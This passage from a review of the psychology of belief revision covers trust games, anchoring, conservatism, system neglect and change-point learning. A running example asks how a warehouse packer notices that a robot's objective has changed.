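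Lack of feedback cannot explain this distrust, because participants saw what the partner would have done even in rounds when they kept their points. Outside the laboratory, lack of feedback often could explain such distrust, because someone who stops dealing with a partner gets no chance to see the partner improve.

Fouragnan's thesis on trust and reputation also found that trust-game players kept relying on prior information about their partners. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants and measured how much people's trust in a partner changed from the start to the end of a game. How much the partner gave back had by far the strongest influence on this change. Prior information about the partner's morality or trustworthiness also affected it, but less, and the partner's social group did not.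 The measure doesn't show how soon people reacted when a partner changed.

### Are bad impressions easier to revise?

The persistent distrust in Stenzel's experiment seems to conflict with the findings of *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018). In these studies, participants predicted the choices of simulated agents who could give another person painful electric shocks in exchange for money. The "good" agent required £2.40 per shock and the "bad" one only 43 pence. The researchers matched the two sequences of choices so that an ideal observer would learn equally fast about both agents. But participants felt less certain about the bad agent and revised their beliefs about it faster.

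Siegel and colleagues then tested a change directly in a preregistered study. Each of 364 participants watched one agent, good or bad, make 30 choices. For the last six, the agent became either more or less willing to harm the other person. The researchers do not report warning participants that this might happen. On a 100-point scale from "nasty" to "nice", participants changed their ratings by an average of 19 points for bad agents and 15 for good ones. The direction of the change made a bigger difference, with ratings moving 22 points when behaviour got worse and 11 when it improved. Ratings changed more for bad agents than for good ones only when behaviour improved.

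In one of the four conditions a bad agent improved, and in another a good agent got worse. If the groups were of similar size, the averages imply that ratings rose by roughly 16 points for the bad agent and fell by roughly 22 for the good one. On this comparison, the two papers' results agree, since people lowered their opinion of a good partner more readily than they raised their opinion of a bad one. The advantage for bad agents appears when both kinds improve, but good agents had less room to rise because their ratings had ended up at around 80 points in earlier studies. Those studies also found faster learning about bad agents, which does not depend on this comparison, so the effect is probably real but narrower than the paper's title suggests.

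Siegel and colleagues think that signs of bad character act as a threat, which makes people less certain and so quicker to learn. When a good agent got worse, participants became less certain, and those whose uncertainty rose most changed their ratings most. This fits the update described earlier, in which doubt about an old belief raises the learning rate.

How people acquire a bad impression may also matter. Siegel's participants formed theirs by watching what the agent did, while Stenzel's were given a score before the game began. Suzuki, Ito and colleagues (2016), in *Involvement of the Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Learning Others' Bad Reputations*, propose that people come to associate the bad feeling a reputation creates with the person, so that seeing the person revives the feeling even if the reputation was false. These experiments can't settle whether first impressions anchor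 later judgments in general.

### Why some revisions are quick

Diaconescu's players were in a good position to notice a change in the adviser's intentions. The researchers had warned them that one might occur, and after each trial they could check the result against the adviser's card. Trusting a dishonest card usually lost them a point. The warning probably helped, because they knew what to look for. But none of these experiments compared warned and unwarned participants, and Siegel's participants changed their ratings within six choices, apparently without a warning.

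Those six choices were unusually informative because the researchers selected situations in which the agent would now do the opposite of what it would have done before. Delgado's participants, by contrast, saw a mixture of kind and unkind acts that followed no simple pattern. Duncan and colleagues note a similar result in earlier research, where people's initial biases shrank more when their partners were clearly fair or unfair than when their partners reciprocated at random.

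Low stakes may explain some of the persistence in Stenzel's experiment. Each round put only ten points at stake, worth one cent, so people lost little by continuing to distrust a partner. Delgado's participants had more to lose and still favoured the good partner, so higher stakes are not always enough to make people revise their impressions.

How slow people appear also depends on what researchers measured. Siegel's main test of the change used ratings, which shifted quickly. If Delgado and colleagues had collected only ratings, their participants would have looked like good learners.

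### From human partners to machines

Many of the partners in these experiments already behaved mechanically. A formula produced the choices of Siegel's agents, and Stenzel's partners followed a script. But people have no reason to think that somebody is behind a warehouse robot's behaviour, and even in the laboratory it can be hard to convince them that somebody is behind a partner's. In the published reviews of *Neural arbitration*, reviewers questioned whether participants had believed that the advice came from other people.

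What people believe about a partner seems to affect how they respond to it. Duncan and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants trusted a friend more than a computer, although both returned money equally often. In a basketball version of Siegel and colleagues' task, participants predicted how well a skilled and an unskilled player would score. The difference in learning disappeared, and participants were no less certain about the unskilled player than about the skilled one. If people think a machine behaves badly because it is incompetent rather than malicious, they may not revise their beliefs as quickly as Siegel and colleagues found they did for bad agents.

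The human partners in these games also changed in only one way, between helping and harming. If a robot starts saving energy, the packer could correctly judge that it is still helping but be wrong about when the next order will arrive.

Another person's goals are also easier to guess than a robot's. Diaconescu's player knew that, like him, his adviser was playing for money, and could try to imagine what would pay. A packer who tries inverse planning on a robot will find it harder, because their own motives are a poor guide to what a developer might tell it to minimise. However, a company can announce in advance which night it will update its robots, whereas a person can change their mind at any time without saying so.

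## Do first impressions act as an anchor?

A packer who can't work out a robot's objective by imagining their own motives can still start from what the robot seemed to be doing last month. Anchoring, the pull of a starting value or first impression on a later judgment, offers a simple explanation of why people revise their beliefs slowly. In this account, people start from the partner's old objective because it comes to mind first, adjust for the new behaviour, and stop at the first belief that seems plausible. They tend to stop short of the right belief because several beliefs along the way may seem plausible. Most of the evidence for this account comes from experiments in which people estimated numbers.

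### Starting values

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get an arbitrary number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel gave 10, and 45 when it gave 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the number's effect on estimates.

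In another demonstration, high school students were given no starting number and had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written in ascending order. The median answer was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed these estimates to students multiplying the first few numbers and then not adjusting upwards far enough. The packer's starting point also comes from their own earlier thinking.

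Epley and Gilovich studied anchors that people supply for themselves. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and work forwards. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants who described their reasoning mentioned adjusting from anchors of this kind, but not from numbers the experimenter had provided. Nodding makes people readier to accept an idea, and participants who nodded while answering stayed closer to their own anchors than those who shook their heads. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Epley and Gilovich concluded that people adjust too little because they stop at the first plausible value, unless they are able and willing to look for a better one.

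The packer adjusts from the old belief, as from an anchor, only if the packer knows that it is out of date. After an announced change, the packer knows that two minutes is now too short for a delivery and might settle on two and a half when the answer is three. If nobody announces the change, the packer has no reason to adjust until they notice it, and a theory about how far people adjust doesn't explain why they fail to notice.

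The packer may also not know which way to adjust. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found that motivation to be accurate moved people further from an anchor only when they were sure of the direction. They give the example of someone who considers the number 500,000 and then guesses that a buffalo has 520,000 hairs. This person had little reason to go up from 500,000, and might well move back towards it if offered money for accuracy. A packer who has read that the robot now saves energy knows which way to adjust, but one who has only seen an odd delivery may not.

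### Do people really stop too early?

Replications have supported the anchoring effect more strongly than the explanation that people adjust too little because they stop thinking too soon. *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2022) repeated three of the original studies with 653 participants in total. Anchoring was robust, but it did not depend on whether people enjoyed thinking, had a second task, or had received a warning about anchoring. If the explanation were right, at least some of these should have mattered. Norris (2019) also found no consistent benefit from a warning in three samples of about 200 people each, although the original study, with 48 people, had found one.

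A more direct test is to limit people's time, since someone who has to stop sooner should end up closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered studies of this kind, with 898 participants. In one, people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either half or double the true length. Estimates after high hints averaged 1,567 kilometres longer than those after low hints, but a two-minute limit on the whole task made no significant difference. That limit may have been too generous, because people given it did not report feeling more hurried. In another study, a seven-second limit cut the average answering time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2, and the anchoring effect still did not grow. Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a confidence interval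 from about −0.05 to 0.09.

The same researchers found no anchoring in a study where people chose between two answers instead of typing a number. The study had 60 participants instead of the planned 100, so it could have missed a small effect. The result is still relevant here because deciding whether a robot is saving time or energy is also a choice between two answers. A packer can adjust an estimated delivery time from two minutes to two and a half, but there may be nothing halfway between two objectives. An intermediate belief would have to be a probability, or a guess that the robot now gives some weight to each.

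Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the current version of the theory, in which people move steadily away from the anchor. They think people may move back and forth instead. Other researchers have proposed that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme, as in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018). Another proposal is that thinking about an anchor brings to mind facts that agree with it. On this view, a packer who wonders whether the robot is still hurrying remembers the times it hurried. Röseler and colleagues consider this explanation falsified, but *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* defends it alongside adjustment. The proposal that stopping early is an efficient use of effort belongs with the limits on attention and memory.

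### Judging other minds

People also seem to anchor when they judge what someone else thinks, but the anchor is usually their own view. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004), students listened to ambiguous answering-machine messages, such as one recommending a comedian. They had already read whether the caller loved or hated the show, so they knew whether the message was sincere or sarcastic. They then judged how it would sound to a friend who did not know this.

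On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), students who judged the caller's real meaning gave average scores of 0.61 after the negative stories and −0.52 after the positive ones. Those who judged the friend's interpretation gave average scores of 0.34 and −0.27. They allowed for the friend's ignorance, but not completely. The friend would hear the same message either way, so the two averages would have been equal if they had.

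In a second study, 96 students made the same judgment by answering yes or no. With a three-second limit, they expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 66 per cent of messages after negative stories and 28 per cent after positive ones. Without the limit, the figures were 50 and 45 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant. Time pressure therefore affected these judgments, although it did not affect those in the later experiments with numbers. The results without the limit also show that people don't always adjust too little.

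Offering a reward for accuracy also improved people's estimates. In a third study, 61 people tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated how many uninformed tasters could tell them apart. The average estimate was 64.8 per cent, or 54.4 per cent when the best estimate would win a $50 voucher. In a separate test, half of the uninformed tasters got it right.

Tamir and Mitchell (2013), in *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences*, looked for evidence of adjustment in response times. In three studies, participants reported their own attitudes and judged those of someone similar or dissimilar to them. If people start from their own attitude and adjust step by step, they should take longer to give an answer that is further from their own. They did, but only when the other person was similar. Wang, Simpson and Todd (2023), in *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies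 social inferences about known others*, ran eight experiments that extended this work to people the participants knew.

None of the partners in these experiments changed their mind, and participants had no old beliefs about them to revise. The results make it plausible that people start from something familiar and correct it when they think about another mind. But a packer probably doesn't see a warehouse robot as similar to themselves, so Tamir and Mitchell's result gives no reason to expect the same process there. The experiments also did not test whether people use a partner's old objective as a starting point in the way they use their own opinions.

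### Other reasons to keep an old belief

A packer who still believes the robot is hurrying may be justified, since months of ramp trips give the packer plenty of information about the robot, and even an ideal observer may need to see several flat trips before changing its mind. Tversky and Kahneman could rule out a justified prior because their anchor was a number from a wheel of fortune, which carried no information about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations.

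To distinguish anchoring from a justified prior, an experimenter could make the robot's past behaviour useless for predicting its next objective, then test whether that behaviour still affects people's beliefs. Suppose one packer has watched a hurried robot and another a thrifty one, and both learn that a coin toss will decide tomorrow's objective. If they believe this, both should start tomorrow considering the two objectives equally likely. If each still favours the objective they saw today, the old belief is acting as an anchor. After an ordinary change of objective, a packer with a justified prior will take as many trips to catch up as the odds require, though one very informative trip can shorten the lag. An anchored packer will revise their belief in the right direction, but by less than the same evidence warrants.

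Confirmation bias here means reading new evidence as support for an old belief. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it did not. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and both reported that their views had become stronger. A packer with this bias might decide that the robot took the flat route to avoid a queue at the ramp, and treat the detour as further proof that the robot prioritises speed. The packer can reasonably use what they know about the robot to explain an odd trip, but it is a mistake to count that explanation as new evidence. The packer's belief could stay the same or even get stronger with each detour, whereas anchoring and a justified prior both predict some movement towards the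 new objective.

In belief perseverance, people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. After learning that the scores had nothing to do with their answers, participants given high scores still rated their ability higher than those given low scores.

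A change of objective doesn't usually discredit the old evidence in this way, because the robot really was hurrying last month. The packer would be showing perseverance if the manager revealed that the robot had been running a demonstration that month, so its routes weren't evidence of its objective, and the packer still expected it to hurry. If the objective then changed, the packer would face the change with confidence that the evidence no longer justified. Someone who misses an unannounced change is relying on evidence that was sound but is now out of date.

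### When early or late evidence counts more

Anchoring doesn't always favour the first impression, because people can take their latest belief as the anchor and update it after each new piece of evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) built their belief-adjustment model on this idea. Its central equation is

S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k × [s(x_k) − R]

Here S_{k−1} and S_k are the person's belief before and after the k-th piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term s(x_k) is how strongly that evidence seems to count, R is the reference point the person compares it with, and w_k is the weight they give it. When people judge whether each piece of evidence is for or against a claim, R is 0 and s(x_k) runs from −1 to 1. The weight then depends on what they already believe. It is α × S_{k−1} for evidence against the claim and β × (1 − S_{k−1}) for evidence in favour, where α and β measure how sensitive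 the person is to each kind.

According to *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993), this builds in a contrast or surprise effect. The more strongly someone believes a claim, the more a piece of negative evidence lowers that belief and the less a piece of positive evidence raises it.

Suppose a packer's belief that the robot is saving time starts at 0.5. Let a ramp trip count as 0.5 and a flat trip as −0.5, with α and β both set to 1. A ramp trip followed by a flat one raises the belief to 0.75 and then lowers it to 0.375. The same trips in reverse order lower it to 0.25 and then raise it to 0.625. The later trip has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. In a primacy effect, the earlier evidence has more influence.

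If each trip favours one objective by 3 to 1, an observer who uses Bayes' rule and assumes the objective is fixed would end at 0.5 in both cases. Researchers therefore often treat order effects as errors. But an ideal observer with a hazard rate of 0.05 would end at 0.47 in the first case and 0.53 in the second, because the later trip is better evidence of what the robot is doing now. Some recency is correct when an objective can change, although the packer in this example shows about four times the correct amount.

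Whether early or late evidence has more influence depends on how people make the judgment. For a short series of mixed evidence, the model predicts recency (late evidence counts more) if people report a belief after each item. If they report only once, at the end, it predicts primacy (early evidence counts more) for simple evidence, because they form a first impression and then adjust it once for everything else. People tend to process complex evidence item by item even when they report only at the end, so the model predicts recency in that case too. People become less responsive over a long series, which pushes the result towards primacy. If all the evidence points the same way and people update after each item, the order should make no difference.

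Experiments support the prediction about mixed evidence. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) found a recency effect among auditors, who review a company's accounts one piece of evidence at a time. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that recency was stronger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, and that it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

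These findings are a problem for a simple anchoring account of slow revision. After ten ramp trips, the belief of the packer in the example would be at 0.9995, and a single flat trip would lower it to 0.50. The ideal observer with a hazard rate of 0.05 would still be at 0.81. A less sensitive packer, with α and β at 0.2, would need five flat trips to drop below 0.5, compared with three for the ideal observer. The same model can therefore produce revision that is too fast or too slow, depending on how far people adjust each time, so knowing that people start from their current belief isn't enough to predict how quickly they will revise it.

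### First impressions of AI systems

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, Nourani and colleagues (2021) tested whether it matters if people see an AI system's strengths or weaknesses first. Participants used a tool that recognised activities in cooking videos to check whether people were following a set of kitchen policies. Each policy involved something the tool did either well or badly, and the researchers varied which kind came first. The tool and its objective stayed the same throughout. The researchers measured how much participants relied on the tool, how accurately they did the task and what they believed the tool could do.

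Participants who saw the tool's strengths first made more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first, because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves but underestimated what the tool could do. Seeing the strengths first therefore gave participants a more accurate picture of the tool's abilities but led them to use it less well.

This looks more like a lasting first impression than a recency effect. It's also hard to justify as good reasoning, because the tool had the same strengths and weaknesses whichever order people saw them in. If participants assumed the tool was fixed, the order shouldn't have mattered, and if they thought it might be changing, the later cases should have counted for more. But the two groups may have noticed different things. Someone who trusts a tool from the start checks it less and so catches fewer of its later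 mistakes. An early impression can then last even if people weigh their evidence fairly, because it affects what evidence they collect.

### After one visible error

People can also give up a good impression very quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed some participants a statistical model's forecasts, including some that were wrong. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The study varied whether participants had seen the model perform and kept the model's objective the same.

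Simple anchoring predicts the opposite, that people who expect a lot from a machine will stay close to that expectation after a mistake or two. The belief-adjustment model fits better because it predicts that negative evidence most affects people who start with a high opinion. Bayes' rule can also produce a sharp drop in someone's opinion if they think a working algorithm never makes mistakes, as it did for the packer who expected the robot to always act optimally.

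Sometimes a visible error has hardly any effect on what people do. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot guided 26 people to a room before a staged emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. Half of them had just seen the robot guide badly, but all 26 followed it in the emergency. The researchers varied how well the robot guided people and measured reliance. People may follow a robot in smoke because they have no better plan, so their behaviour doesn't prove that they still thought well of it.

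People can also lose trust in a system sharply without understanding that its objective has changed. After a few slow deliveries, the packer might stop relying on the robot and fetch urgent orders by hand, but still believe that the robot's objective is speed and that it has become bad at achieving it.

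## Can limited attention and memory explain slow revision?

Anchoring theories describe where a belief starts and how far it moves, but they don't explain why people stop short of the right answer. One possible explanation is bounded rationality, which means reasoning under limits of time, attention, memory and information. A packer with orders to fill can't study every trip a robot makes, remember them all and work out the odds. Several theories use these limits to explain slow revision, but they can also make people revise too fast.

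### Conservatism

The classic evidence of slow revision comes from urn experiments in the 1960s. Suppose one urn holds 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, and another holds the reverse. An experimenter picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, putting each back before drawing the next. Eight are red. Each red chip favours the mostly red urn by 7 to 3, and each blue chip cancels out a red one. The four surplus red chips therefore make the odds in favour of that urn (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 0.97. People typically give a much lower figure. An answer of 0.75, for example, would be about right if there were only one surplus red chip.

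Psychologists use the term conservatism when people change a belief in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires. In three experiments, Phillips and Edwards (1966, *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*) found that participants were usually conservative, whatever the starting probabilities. Conservatism stayed constant as participants saw more data and was weaker when each piece of data was less informative. Participants learned more when the researchers paid them according to their answers. Each series of draws came from a single, unchanging urn, so the experiments tested how people identify a fixed state and did not require them to notice a switch.

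Researchers have disagreed about the cause of this conservatism. People may misjudge how much evidence each chip provides. Someone who treats the urns as 60:40 will reach only 0.84, even if they combine the draws perfectly. Alternatively, people may understand each chip but combine the draws badly, for example by averaging where they should multiply. Errors in combining draws should have no effect after one draw and a larger effect after many, which is hard to reconcile with Phillips and Edwards's finding that conservatism stayed constant as the data grew.

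Revision could also look slower than it is because of how people report their beliefs. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, proposed that people distort their beliefs when they report them. A packer who avoids extreme numbers might say "70 per cent" but act as if certain. Random error has a similar effect, because when the right answer is 97 per cent, an answer can be too low by much more than it can be too high.

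Finally, participants may not trust the experiment. Someone who suspects that the experimenter makes up half the draws by tossing a coin should treat each chip as 60:40 evidence, and for that person 0.84 is the correct answer. The person who misjudged the urns also reached 0.84, but by mistake, so we can't tell from the answer alone which of them reasoned badly. Similarly, a packer who ignores a notice about the robot's new setting may be slow to learn, or may remember that the last two notices were wrong.

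### When to stop thinking

Herbert Simon pointed out in the 1950s that a chess player would have to consider about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations to find the best move. He argued that people instead accept solutions that are good enough. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017), Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues go further and claim that people who stop early are making the best use of their time.

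In their model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to their current estimate. They are more likely to accept the change if the new value is plausible and the current one is not. After enough steps, the estimate would be right on average, wherever it started. But each step takes time, so the person takes the number of steps that minimises the combined expected loss from time and error. That number is very small, so the final estimate is biased towards the starting value. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) used an earlier version of the model to show that decisions can be reasonably accurate long before the starting value stops mattering.

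For example, suppose a packer's plan for the day is off by 40 points because it is still based on the robot's old objective. The packer will lose 1 point for each point of error that remains, and each step of thought removes a fifth of the remaining error. The error therefore falls from 40 to 32, 25.6, 20.5, 16.4, 13.1, 10.5 and 8.4. If the packer also loses 2 points for each step, a step is worth taking only if it removes more than 2 points of error. The seventh step removes 2.1 points but an eighth would remove only 1.7, so the packer should stop after seven steps, at an error of about 8.4. If the packer loses 4 points for each step, the packer should stop after four steps, at about 16.4.

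If each step of thinking carries a 2-point penalty, a packer who stops when the error is 8.4 has a total penalty of 22 points for the thinking and the error. Getting the error below 1 would take 17 steps and bring the total to 35 points.

The packer can't tell how much error remains without knowing the right answer. In Lieder and colleagues' model, people therefore decide in advance how many steps to take, whereas Epley and Gilovich proposed that people stop at the first plausible value. Someone who always takes seven steps keeps about 21 per cent of their initial error, so a bigger change in the robot's objective would leave them with a larger remaining error.

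*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) tested the model by penalizing people separately for time and for error. Thirty online participants predicted when a commuter would get on a bus, based on the timetable, the commuter's arrival at the stop and examples of earlier departures. The researchers excluded six who misunderstood the task. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. Depending on the condition, participants lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 for every unit of error, both or neither.

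Participants seemed to start from an estimated delay of about seven and a half minutes and move part of the way towards the true delay. They covered 31.0 per cent of the distance when they lost points for taking time, compared with 50.7 per cent when they didn't. They covered 50.1 per cent when they lost points for errors, compared with 31.6 per cent when they didn't. A second experiment, in which the researchers supplied the starting value, confirmed both effects. Because the buses were late partly at random, nobody could have covered the whole distance, so these percentages don't show how much better people could have done. The differences between conditions are more informative, and the model predicts them.

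These results conflict with those of Röseler and colleagues, who found that deadlines made people answer faster but did not increase anchoring. Unlike a deadline, a charge for each second lets people decide how long to spend on a problem. But both should reduce the number of steps people take, so the model predicts more anchoring in either case.

### Neglecting the system behind the signal

The urn and bus experiments had no change for participants to detect. Massey and Wu (2005) added one in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. Each series started with a mostly red urn, but before any draw the computer could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Forty people at the University of Chicago watched series of ten draws and, after each draw, estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

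The researchers varied the precision of the signals by using urns split 60:40, 75:25 or 90:10. They also varied the hazard rate, the chance of a switch before each draw, from 2 to 20 per cent. Participants could see both figures on screen throughout, earned more for accurate answers, and learned after each series whether and when the switch had happened.

Suppose the first ball is blue. With 60:40 urns and a 2 per cent hazard rate, the probability of a switch is only 3 per cent. With 90:10 urns and a 20 per cent hazard rate, it is 69 per cent. Someone who looks mainly at the ball might answer 30 per cent both times, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people react to individual signals but give too little weight to how reliable the signals are and how often the environment changes. People therefore tend to underreact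 when signals are precise and change is common, and to overreact when signals are noisy and change is rare.

Participants' answers followed this pattern, although they underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, most of all when signals were most precise and the hazard rate was highest. In that condition, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimates by 23 percentage points, but it raised them by 12. With the noisiest signals and the lowest hazard rate, it should have raised them by 6 points but raised them by 2. The model that Massey and Wu fitted to all the answers implies that people treated a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if it were about 2.1, and one of 9 as if it were about 5.5.

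Overreaction was much clearer when another 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, earning 9 cents for each correct answer. They changed their predictions 42 per cent more often than an ideal observer, who first predicts blue when the probability of a switch passes 0.5. When signals were precise and change was frequent, students waited until the evidence put that probability at 0.90 on average, but they predicted blue at 0.11 when signals were noisy and change was rare.

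How people give their answers seems to affect how slowly they appear to revise their beliefs. Massey and Wu suggest that people who report probabilities may anchor on their previous answer and make small adjustments, whereas people who choose a colour can only stay or switch. A packer could look too slow when reporting a probability after each trip, but too hasty when choosing whether to clear the bench for a two-minute or a three-minute delivery.

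Random error could produce some of this pattern, so Massey and Wu ran a further study with 32 students in which different series led to nearly the same correct answer. For example, the correct probability of a change was 0.41 both for three red balls followed by three blue ones, with noisy signals and rare change, and for red, red, blue, red, blue, red, with precise signals and frequent change. If the students had made only random errors, they should have given similar answers to both kinds of series. But they gave higher probabilities when the balls looked more like a change, and 29 of the 32 mostly showed the predicted pattern.

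System neglect may also help explain conservatism. Massey and Wu point out that in Edwards's results from the 1960s, people revised their beliefs too much when the urns were split 55:45. Conservatism may have seemed universal partly because researchers often used more informative urns.

Forgetting can't explain the slow revision, because the figures were always on the screen. Massey and Wu think that people focus on the signals and much less on the system that produces them. Practice helped a little early in the first study, but participants still neglected the system at the end. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a newer study with 30 participants, found that the same model described their over- and underreactions well.

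In the warehouse, system neglect would lead a packer to overreact to one detour by an unreliable robot whose settings nobody changes, and to underreact to a clear change of route by a reliable robot that is updated every week. People in Massey and Wu's experiments knew exactly how reliable the signals were and how likely the system was to change, but a packer would have to estimate both.

### Learning faster after a surprise

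People do adapt to change to some extent. *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (Nassar, 2012) describes an experiment, first published in 2010, in which 30 people predicted the next number in a series. The numbers were scattered around an average that jumped without notice, about once every 25 numbers. Participants knew that the process would change, but not how often. After each number, they moved their prediction some fraction of the way towards it, and the researchers used that fraction as the learning rate.

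Nassar and colleagues compared participants with a simplified ideal observer, whose learning rate is

learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω) / (r + 1)

Here Ω is the probability that the average has just jumped, and r is the estimated number of observations since the previous jump. Suppose r is 9. If the latest number looks ordinary, Ω is close to 0 and the observer moves the estimate about a tenth of the way towards that number. If Ω is 0.5, the observer moves it 55 per cent of the way. If Ω is 1, the observer moves it all the way, then a half, a third and a quarter of the way towards the next three numbers as evidence about the new average builds up.

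Participants' learning rates also rose after a jump and then fell gradually, but they rose less than the model's. When the researchers fitted the model to each participant's predictions, the hazard rates were mostly well above the true 0.04, as if participants expected jumps too often. This fits the idea of system neglect, because participants overreacted to ordinary variation and underreacted to strong evidence.

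Nassar offers two explanations for the weak reaction. Participants may have given too little weight to how surprising a number was, or they may have thought the average also drifted a little all the time. Adding either assumption improved the model's fit for all 30 people. Expecting drift would be reasonable for a packer whose robot gets small adjustments as well as complete changes of objective.

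People also differed widely, with average learning rates from 0.07 to 0.71. Those with high fitted hazard rates did relatively well just after a jump and relatively badly in stable periods. In a version of the task where people also reported their confidence, the most confident tended to revise their predictions the fastest. Nassar and colleagues think these people took errors as signs of change rather than noise. A packer who sounds sure of what the robot is doing isn't necessarily slow to revise that belief.

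### Can forgetting speed up revision?

An ideal observer in Nassar's task would need an enormous memory because it would have to keep a separate prediction for every point at which the last jump could have happened. If it also had to learn the hazard rate, the number of predictions would grow with the cube of the number of observations, reaching about eight million after 200 observations, which is more than anyone can keep track of.

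The simplified observer keeps only its current prediction and an estimate of the time since the last jump, yet it performs almost as well as the full version. Participants in Nassar's experiment did much worse than the simplified observer, so a lack of memory for past numbers can't be the whole explanation. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) proposed another shortcut, which combines a few simple learning rules, and reported that it matched human performance. *Correction* (Wilson, Nassar and colleagues, 2018) reported an error that changed some of that paper's results.

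Forgetting old evidence can even speed up revision. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* compares two ways people might learn how often an automated system is right. In one, they count every success and failure and assume the true rate never changes. In the other, they keep only a running estimate and move it partway towards each new result.

Suppose a system is right in 90 of its first 100 cases and then in only half of the next 20. Someone who counts every case equally now estimates its reliability at 100 out of 120, or 83 per cent. Someone who keeps a running estimate and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result ends up at around 55 per cent, because most of the old evidence has faded. Forgetting helps here because the old evidence is out of date.

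People revise more slowly when they forget the new evidence. In the earlier example with a hazard rate of 0.05, one flat trip reduced the packer's confidence in the old objective to 0.81. If the packer forgets each flat trip before the next one and returns to the old level of confidence, that confidence will never fall below 0.81, however many flat trips follow.

### Inattention and noisy thinking

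People can't use evidence they never noticed. Suppose the same packer starts with 0.97 confidence in the old objective but looks up only on every third trip. The objective changes, and the robot takes the flat route every time. After three trips, the packer has seen one detour, and confidence in the old objective should still be 0.65. After six trips and two observed detours, it should fall to 0.34. The packer has used the evidence correctly but has taken twice as long to revise as someone who watched every trip.

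Economists use the term "rational inattention" for people rationing their attention according to the effort it takes and the benefit they expect. A packer who does this should look up more often when missing a change would have serious consequences or when changes are common. After months without a change, looking up less often may be sensible, although the packer will then take longer to notice the next one.

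People can also watch closely and still miss a change because they lack the right model for interpreting what they see. In *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011) repeated a learning experiment with instructions that left participants less certain about how the task worked. Participants remained unaware that the odds could change suddenly, and Bayesian updating explained their choices no better than simple trial-and-error learning did.

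Another limit is that people are often unsure whether they have worked out the right answer, which Enke and Graeber (2023) call cognitive uncertainty. In their experiments, people who were more uncertain in this way gave answers that depended less on the true probabilities and stayed closer to the middle. Making a problem more complex had the same effect. In an urn task, answers closer to the middle would look like conservatism.

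Noisy thinking could also cause system neglect. Someone with only a rough sense of how strong the evidence is may assume that its strength is closer to average than it seems. Suppose the average likelihood ratio is 3 and the person settles halfway between that and the true value on a logarithmic scale. They will treat a ratio of 1.5 as 2.1 and a ratio of 9 as 5.2, close to the 2.1 and 5.5 implied by Massey and Wu's model. Other assumptions about how far people move towards the average would fit less well, so the match shows only that this explanation could work.

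### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in what should make people revise their beliefs faster.

| Explanation | Higher stakes | More time to think | Warning that a change is possible | Clearer signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged or badly combined evidence | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Faster, but still too slow |
| Distrust of the evidence | Little effect | Little effect | Faster if people believe the warning | Faster if people trust the source |
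| Stopping early to save effort | Faster | Faster if the time is cheap | Faster if it shows which way to adjust | Faster if they make each step more useful |
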